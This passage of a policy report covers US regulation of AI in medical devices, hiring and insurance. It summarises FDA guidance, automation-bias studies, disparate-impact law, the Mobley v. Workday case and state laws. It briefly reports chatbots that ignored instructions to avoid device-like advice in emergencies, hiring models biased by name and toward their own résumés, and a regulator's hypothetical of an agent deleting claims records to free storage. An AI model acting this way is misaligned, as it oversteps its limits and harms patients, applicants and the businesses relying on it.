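One of these conditions is hard to meet when a chatbot explains the readings. Gonzalez and Newberger report that a wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but may not describe the reading as abnormal. A user whose wristband shows very high blood pressure will probably ask the chatbot whether that is normal, and an honest answer could make the product a medical device.

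Neither document excludes AI by name. The decision-support guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method a developer might disclose, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) says the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI. The same four criteria therefore apply to a twenty-year-old program that checks for drug interactions and to a new language model. Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, nevertheless promoted both documents as a way to encourage investment in AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

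Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Arnold & Porter see "major interpretive changes" to the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger see a broader reading of the exemption and ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA softened its stance on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

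Each reading is right about part of the guidance. The new wording on patterns and signals mostly restates what the 2022 guidance already said. The policies on single recommendations and blood pressure do loosen the rules, since products that needed FDA review in December 2025 could be sold without it a month later. The National Law Review notes that the FDA defended some of the old positions as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them. It then changed them without asking for public comment.

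The loosening is easy to undo, though, because the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against single-recommendation tools. They still fail the third criterion and are legally devices. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes them as "non-device" software, which goes further than the guidance does.

### One language model, three uses

Whether a model counts as a medical device can depend on who is asking and what information they give it. In this example, a company builds a medical assistant on a general-purpose language model and sells it for the uses below.

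| Intended use | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor enters a pneumonia patient's history and gets a list of treatment options | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | It can meet all four criteria |
| The doctor gets one recommended antibiotic | A device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | It fails the third criterion and falls under enforcement discretion |
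| The patient enters the same history and asks what to take | A device | The third criterion covers only advice to professionals |
| The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows pneumonia | A device | The first criterion rules out analysing medical images |

The classification in the first row is uncertain. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer told doctors that it was trained on 100,000 cases, but did not explain how the cases were distributed or which variables had most influenced a recommendation. The developer of a general-purpose language model would struggle to provide either piece of information. The assistant could quote a guideline to support its recommendation, which a doctor could check, and the FDA allows alternative ways of meeting the fourth criterion. But a language model's explanation is itself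 generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

A general chatbot is even harder to classify, because all four criteria, like the definition of a device, depend on intention. The FDA infers intention from evidence such as a company's claims and a product's design. A developer that markets a chatbot for general use and states that it is not for diagnosis can argue that the chatbot is not a device, even though it will answer the patient in the third row and read the X-ray in the fourth. In a 2024 paper for its advisers, the FDA acknowledged that generative devices may rely on models that are not themselves medical devices.

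### How general chatbots behave when people ask for medical advice

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether models keep to this distinction in practice. Using prompts based on FDA guidance, they told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay within the non-device criteria, then described patients who needed preventive care and patients in emergencies. Both models stayed within the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave specific diagnoses and treatment instructions, some of which, such as starting intravenous fluids, only a trained clinician could carry out.

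Those models are now old, and the experiment used the 2022 guidance, under which any single specific answer counted as device-like. The central result still holds after the January changes because urgent advice is still a device function. It suggests that a developer cannot keep a chatbot outside the definition of a medical device through instructions alone.

Newer work has tested whether device-like advice is any good. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK one of ten medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no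 better than the control group. Users left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those they received, problems a developer would miss if it tested its model without users.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and says that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it soon afterwards with 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, giving 960 responses. In cases that doctors had classed as emergencies, it recommended too low a level of urgency 52% of the time. This figure may no longer hold, since developers update such products often. A device maker would have had to produce comparable evidence before launch, but in this case it came from outside researchers after the public had started using the product.

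Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put the same medical questions to successive generations of models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models interpreting medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A disclaimer is part of the evidence that a chatbot isn't meant for medical use, though it does little to make bad advice safe.

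### What the FDA has done about chatbots since January

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service could find none that used generative AI. MedTech Dive reported after the summer that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In March, the agency gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative application for patients. That status speeds up review but does not permit sale.

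On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper ranks risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For evaluation before sale, it is considering an approach inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*.

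The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not settle which generative functions are devices, which Covington calls a threshold issue for many developers. The same uncertainty applies to agentic systems, since the FDA expects only some of them to be devices. The agency's web page for the paper states that it is not guidance and does not propose a policy change. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

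Meanwhile, the agency is experimenting with enforcement discretion. Under a pilot called TEMPO, it plans to let selected digital health devices into a Medicare payment programme without enforcing some of the agency's requirements, and to collect data on how the devices perform. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that medical AI is now reaching patients before its safety has been proven. The pilot would be a larger concession than the January guidance because it would cover products that everyone agrees are devices.

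The boundary is least clear in mental health. An app that helps users manage everyday stress is a wellness product, while one that treats depression is a device, but a conversation with either could look much the same. In a paper for its advisory committee, the FDA described growing demand for "AI therapists", some of which offer diagnoses and some of which work without a clinician's oversight. Mondaq reports that when the committee met in November 2025, its experts asked for a clearer distinction between devices and wellness products. The January wellness guidance does not contain one, and the Congressional Research Service still lists wellness chatbots among the products whose status is uncertain.

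### State laws on AI therapy

Several states acted in 2025 without waiting for the FDA. States have traditionally regulated who may practise a profession, so they could consider whether a chatbot was practising therapy without deciding whether it was a medical device.

Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and, under some conditions, for support such as preparing notes. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits AI providers from representing that their systems can provide mental or behavioural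 health care, with penalties of up to $15,000.

Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also limits their suppliers' sale of users' data and advertising within the conversation. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from using terms or design features that suggest an AI system is a licensed health professional.

The Illinois definition of therapy includes services that "improve" a person's mental health, so an app that the FDA would leave alone as a wellness product may be illegal there. Nevada's and California's laws mainly target what companies claim. A general chatbot whose developer makes no such claims may comply with both laws and still spend hours discussing a user's depression. The strictest of these laws may also push people from specialised apps, some of which clinicians helped to design, towards general chatbots, though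 it is too early to say whether that is happening. Families have sued chatbot developers over deaths.

### Whether a clinician's review is an adequate safeguard

The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that software needs less regulation if a professional can check its reasoning. This has some merit, because a doctor can examine the patient, knows things missing from the record, and can lose their licence. The FDA also excludes urgent decisions from the exemption, since checking is least realistic there.

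The main objection is automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. The agency considers this bias when deciding whether software meets the fourth criterion, and notes that it gets worse under time pressure. But experiments have found a strong effect even when there was no emergency.

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Software that reads mammograms does count as a device, but the study is still relevant to review because the radiologists had the image in front of them and could disregard the suggestion.

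The fourth criterion relies on explanations, and in 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they help clinicians when a model is biased. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also displayed an explanation that exposed its bias, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased advice alone. The explanations were highlighted areas on X-rays, which are harder to interpret than a cited guideline, so text might work better.

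A trial by Qazi and colleagues, released in 2025, tested how written advice from a language model affected 44 doctors' diagnostic reasoning. All had received 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and half saw advice without errors. The doctors shown errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors were better prepared than most and had little reason to hurry.

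Doctors also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored about 90%. Review by doctors is a weak check because it discards correct answers as well as letting errors through.

None of this shows that decision-support software makes care worse overall. Its value depends heavily on its own error rate. If a doctor who errs in 15% of cases alone uses software that errs in 5%, accepts half of its mistakes, corrects the other half and never overrules a right answer, the doctor's error rate drops to 2.5%. If the software errs in 30% of cases, the same doctor still errs in 15%. A premarket review would examine the software's error rate, but the fourth criterion waives that review on the ground that a doctor will check the output. The FDA recommends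 that developers report validation results to doctors, but no regulator has to see those results before the software is sold.

The FDA has also removed some of its advice on how to produce such results. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. The FDA's decision-support guidance of 29 January still lists a document with the same title among its existing policies.

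### How the assumption moves malpractice risk to the clinician

In a malpractice case, the patient has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. Using software rarely changes that test. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, said in 2024 that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the decision.

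The fourth criterion strengthens the case against the doctor. To stay outside the device definition and so avoid FDA review, a developer must intend that clinicians rely primarily on their own judgement, and it will normally say so in the labelling. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and the patient is harmed, the developer can cite the label to argue that the doctor misused the product. Whether that argument succeeds depends on state law, and the patient may still sue the developer as well as the doctor.

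Ignoring the software can also be a legal risk for doctors. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in one of two cases, about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, which about 650 of them judged, the share siding with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved, 72.9% when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, and 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed. An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, with 2,000 adults, found that doctors can lower their risk of liability by accepting AI advice to provide standard care, but that rejecting AI advice to depart from standard care gives no similar protection.

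These are survey responses, and real juries deliberate, but the direction of the results is clear enough for a defence lawyer to base advice on. A cautious doctor has a legal reason to agree with the software in most cases. Like automation bias, that reason discourages the independent judgement on which the exclusion depends.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is sound as far as testing goes, because a hospital cannot inspect a model's training data, and a doctor who sees twenty patients a day will not notice that a tool is wrong 3% more often for one group of them.

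But the request would only partly help. The FDA can require a developer to test a device and report its failures, yet state courts decide who pays an injured patient. The request also covers only devices. If software meets the four criteria, the FDA has no device authority over its developer, and the doctor's own review remains the main check.

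## Employment: withdrawn federal guidance and the state rules that remain

In January 2025, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. Over the next eighteen months, it also stopped pursuing claims of disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits hiring software. Under this theory, a neutral practice is discriminatory if it has an unequal and unjustified effect on a protected group, even without proof of intent. The EEOC's change on disparate impact applies to every way of choosing workers, including written exams and height requirements, whereas the banking agencies singled out generative and agentic AI.

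Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against job discrimination, still prohibits disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, and several states have their own rules.

### How a claimant shows disparate impact

The Supreme Court first recognised these claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

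Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the way the EEOC has applied the theory, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
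3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, lawyers often start with a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares the rates at which two groups pass. Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants for a warehouse job:

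| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Advanced to interview | 240 | 112 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |

The ratio of the rates is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to advance 128 Black applicants, 16 more than it did, to reach 0.80. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between groups of this size, so it is an unlikely explanation for the 12-point gap here.

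The rule is unreliable for very small and very large groups. If 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio of 0.75 fails the rule, but one more woman would close the gap. If software screens 100,000 men and 100,000 women and advances 42% and 38%, the ratio of 0.90 passes, even though 4,000 fewer women advance and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The guidelines allow for both situations, and the second is more common now that one vendor's product may screen applicants for thousands of employers.

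Ratios also compound across hiring stages. If a résumé filter and an automated interview each have a ratio of 0.85, each passes on its own, but their combined ratio is about 0.72.

### Why the theory matters for software

The alternative to disparate impact is disparate treatment, in which the claimant must prove that the employer acted because of race, sex or another protected trait. This is hard to prove when software makes the choice, because a language model has no motive that a court could find and the employer that bought it may not know how it ranks people.

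If a model trained on past hires marks applicants down for gaps in employment, it will probably reject women at a higher rate than men, because women more often take time out to raise children. A claim of intentional discrimination would fail if nobody at the vendor or the employer wanted that result, but a disparate-impact claim could still succeed if the gaps don't predict job performance.

Some hiring software contains evidence of intent to discriminate. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that its software had been programmed to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC could bring the same case today, but a case over a language model that learned a similar bias from its training data would be much harder to pursue.

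### The federal retreat

The guidance the EEOC removed was modest. One document, described by Insurance Journal (2023) on its release, explained how Title VII applies to automated systems in hiring and promotion. It applied the four-fifths rule to algorithms and warned employers that they could be responsible for a vendor's tool. Another document covered disability law. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found both still missing in March 2026.

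The changes in enforcement went further. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's account, reports that within about a month the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims. In September 2025, an internal memo told EEOC offices to close, by the end of that month, any charge that rested only on disparate impact. (A charge is the complaint that a worker files with the agency.)

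The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), approved on 4 June, formalized the policy. The agency will bring no disparate-impact lawsuits and will avoid the theory in investigations "to the maximum degree possible". The previous plan had named AI in hiring as a priority. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain inherent biases.

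Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office said an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It said the claimant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well. Under this test, the employer in the warehouse example could probably defend its software by showing it saves recruiters time.

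The office mainly argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer threatened with liability will adjust its decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination. The worry applies to software too, since a developer can easily add points to one group's scores, a kind of adjustment that Title VII has banned since 1991.

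But *Ricci* also allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone. Removing employment gaps from a model before launch looks much more like designing a test than throwing out its results. Alternatives are also easier to test in software, because an employer can run the same applications through a changed model and compare the results, whereas nobody knows how the New Haven firefighters would have done on a different exam. The office would still reject an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, and that standard is hard to meet when the employer holds the data.

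The Uniform Guidelines are likely to be withdrawn next. The Office of Personnel Management has removed references to them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection be job related. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC expected to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review. DirectEmployers (2026) notes, however, that the White House extended the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements to June 2029, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful.

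The EEOC has also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, Colvin reported in October (*EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). That guidance mattered for automated background checks, which can reject everyone with a record in seconds.

### What private claimants can do and what they have lost

The Justice Department's opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable, though it predicts that the opinion's arguments will appear in future lawsuits. The opinion also does not address age discrimination claims, which arise under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under that statute since 2005.

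An applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. In the past, the agency might then have asked the employer for its selection data, and issued a subpoena if the employer refused, before any lawsuit and at no cost to the applicant. Now the applicant has to sue to get that data, and normally gets discovery only if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. To survive, the complaint must identify the practice that caused the harm, but a rejected applicant often does not know whether software read the application.

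Claimants who win a disparate-impact case under Title VII can recover lost pay and legal fees, but not damages for emotional distress or punitive damages. That gives a lawyer little reason to spend years on a case and hire a statistician for one warehouse applicant, so most private cases will depend on grouping many applicants together.

The loss may grow, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the annual reports in which larger employers list their workers by race, sex and type of job. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they cannot prove that a screening tool is biased, but they can help the agency decide where to look.

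Federal enforcement against AI hiring tools was limited even before the guidance was withdrawn. The EEOC's best-known action over hiring software, the iTutorGroup case, concerned intentional discrimination. The main change is the loss of the prospect of investigation, which gave employers a reason to ask vendors for test results.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main private lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used Workday's software and had got none.

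Title VII applies to employers and their agents. Mobley argued that Workday became the employers' agent when they gave it a job their own staff used to do, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The EEOC supported his theories in a brief in April 2024. Without such a theory, he would have had to sue each employer over a product that only the vendor fully understood.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the agency theory in July 2024, at the stage where a court assumes that the complaint is true. She distinguished Workday's product from a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants without delegating any of the decision. A rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, helped his case. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, which shows how much such lawsuits depend on disparate impact.

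In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim. A collective is a group lawsuit that people must choose to join, and the test for preliminary certification is lenient. Workday had said in a filing that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications. The National Law Review inferred that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, but a little over 15,000 have joined.

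The court then had to decide whom to notify. Workday wanted to leave out the features of HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024, because they used different technology. In July 2025 Lin included them and ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched them on. Applicants could not have obtained this information themselves, since employers rarely tell them which features they use, though it does not show whether the software is biased.

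In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss further claims, which Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, describes as disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states instead.

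Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) covers the latest filings, of 10 November. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says would sweep in millions of applicants. Workday opposes them and asks Lin to break up the age collective. It makes these arguments:

- Each customer configures the software, and recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.
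- Two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data.
- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the software ever scored them.
- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is fair, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and a rejection alone is not evidence that software played a part. But a list of rejected applicants can neither prove nor rule out that the features disadvantaged older people. It would be more useful to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the features. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery does not include it. After more than three years of litigation, the plaintiffs may therefore be unable to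 do the calculation in the warehouse example for the claim that has advanced furthest.

Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, or whether Workday was in fact its customers' agent.

### State rules

California and Illinois have filled much of the gap the EEOC left. California's regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, prohibit automated systems that discriminate, intentionally or in effect. They treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, much as Mobley asks the federal court to do. They do not require bias testing, but they make evidence of it relevant to a claim, which gives employers a reason to test.

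HB 3773 amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. They must also tell applicants and employees when they use AI for employment decisions. Repeat offenders can face penalties of up to $70,000 per violation.

Colorado's law has changed since the National Law Review described it in March 2026. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of their high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, after a long dispute with industry, with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act relies on disclosure. Deployers must tell people when a covered system will influence an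 important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and offer a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

By contrast, Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate. Under the act, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

| | Who must comply | Tools that only assist a person | Records | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
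| California | Employers with five or more employees, and their agents | Covered if they facilitate a decision | Four years | State agency and applicants |
| Illinois | Employers with at least one employee in the state | Covered | No special period for AI in HB 3773 | State agency and applicants |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Developers and deployers | Covered if they materially influence a decision | Three years | Attorney general |
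| Texas | Developers and deployers | Covered, but only for intentional discrimination | No hiring-specific period | Attorney general |

None of these laws exempts generative AI as such, and the Illinois definition expressly includes it. The Illinois and California rules would both apply if a recruiter pasted fifty résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for the best five. California exempts ordinary software such as spreadsheets and word processors, but only if it does not make an employment decision. The employer would probably have to keep the chatbot conversation for four years, which could be difficult if the recruiter used a personal account. The chatbot's developer is a less likely defendant than Workday because it sold a general tool and never agreed to screen applicants.

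Colorado's 2024 act would have exempted chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language and are subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision. A separate set of California privacy rules is narrower still, covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Those rules apply to automated decisions from January 2027.

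In New York City, employers decide for themselves whether a hiring tool needs a bias audit. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a human conclusion. An employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score less weight. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found 18 published audits. The National Law Review reports that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that state auditors who looked at the websites of 32 employers found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

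Federal efforts to override state AI laws could undo some of the states' employment protections, but much of that protection comes from older civil rights statutes. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025 and cited the federal retreat as their reason.

### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers can test for bias without an employer's records by sending a model the same résumé under different names. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan did this with three models that rank documents by similarity, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%.

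A 2025 study of chat models found a different pattern. An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 made-up résumés for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than otherwise identical men, but scored Black men lower than white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. If the usual hiring rate is 40%, a drop of 3 points gives a ratio of 0.925, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 but would affect thousands of people at the scale of a large vendor.

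Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple tests can miss hiring bias. Models that had seemed fair became biased when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, the same gap as in the warehouse example, but in favour of Black over white candidates and of women over men. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably fix this. Changing the models' internal processing usually cut the gap to below 2.5 points, so developers have a technical remedy if they are given a reason to use it.

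These models are now old, and the results conflict too much to predict which way a current model would lean. An employer therefore has to test its own setup, including its prompts. The findings also create a difficulty for the EEOC, which now emphasises discrimination against white people and men. If a model rejects a white man only because of his name, he may have trouble proving that any person intended it, and the agency has given up the disparate-impact theory, which doesn't require proof of intent.

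Human review does not reliably correct a biased ranking. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. They followed severely biased recommendations up to about 90% of the time. This supports California's decision to cover tools that only assist a recruiter, and counts against New York's narrower approach.

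Language models can also be unfair in ways that discrimination law does not cover. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves over those written by people or other models. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. An applicant's choice of model is not a protected trait, so a rejected applicant would have no discrimination claim unless the preference also disadvantaged a protected group.

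## Insurance: AI used by insurers and AI excluded from liability policies

State insurance regulators have not carved generative or agentic AI out of their rules. An insurer that decides claims with a language model must obey the same laws as one that uses an older statistical model, and examiners in several states have begun to ask about both. The carve-outs in this sector are in the liability policies that insurers sell to other businesses. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to these policies. A shop or builder whose policy has the exclusion may have to pay its own legal fees and any damages if it is sued over such harm.

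### How states regulate insurers' use of AI

US states regulate insurance, and their chief regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model documents that each state can adopt, change or ignore. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. According to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), decisions affecting consumers that AI makes or supports must comply with all insurance laws, including the bans on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. The Wisconsin regulator also expects insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI.

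The bulletin covers both generative and agentic AI, because its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce content such as text and images, and systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy.

The bulletin is guidance, but the insurance statutes it is based on bind insurers in every state. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to a list from the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own insurance rules or guidance, and Colorado's is a binding regulation. The other 22 states had neither, so insurers there are still bound by the statutes but have no state guidance on applying them to AI, much like employers after the EEOC withdrew its guidance.

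The NAIC is also writing a set of questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the NAIC dropped the original name, "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", to reduce confusion about its purpose. The supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026.

The draft the NAIC (2026) prepared for a meeting on 31 August has four parts. An insurer first counts its AI systems in each business area, from marketing to claims. It then describes how it governs them. For each high-risk model, it reports the testing, the known limitations and any action regulators have taken. The last part covers data, including driving behaviour, medical records and facial recognition.

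The form has a column for generative and agentic models next to one for generalised linear models, the family of statistical models that includes the scoring regression in the banking example. Examiners may also ask how the insurer assesses a system's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse its actions. An insurance examiner can therefore use the same form to ask about both the regression and the agent, whereas the federal banking agencies' April guidance covers the regression but leaves out the agent.

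One weakness of the supplement is that each insurer sets its own criteria for high risk. An insurer that rates its claims agent as moderate risk may not have to describe it in detail, although an examiner can ask for a list of all its models with their ratings. Another weakness is that state regulators don't have to use the supplement, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* notes. But states have legal powers to examine insurers, and Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warns that some could make participation in the pilot mandatory. The working group aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting.

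In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the group that agentic AI in insurance was mostly in early pilots, in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions. When he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. He had seen little documentation to support this, and the experiments on doctors and recruiters described earlier give reason to doubt how much such review achieves. He also argued, as the OCC did three months later, that the labels "predictive", "generative" and "agentic" do not show how much is at stake. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, said, as an example, that an employee can correct a chatbot's misinformation to a customer, but a company may not recover if an agent permanently deletes its claims records to free up storage.

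Several states are now considering further steps:

- California will require insurers to assess how AI, among other risks, could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).
- California is also surveying insurers about their use of AI, with answers due on 30 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the results will help the state decide whether it needs more safeguards.
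- New York's financial regulator has asked companies about agentic AI, including agents that automate insurance functions, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026).
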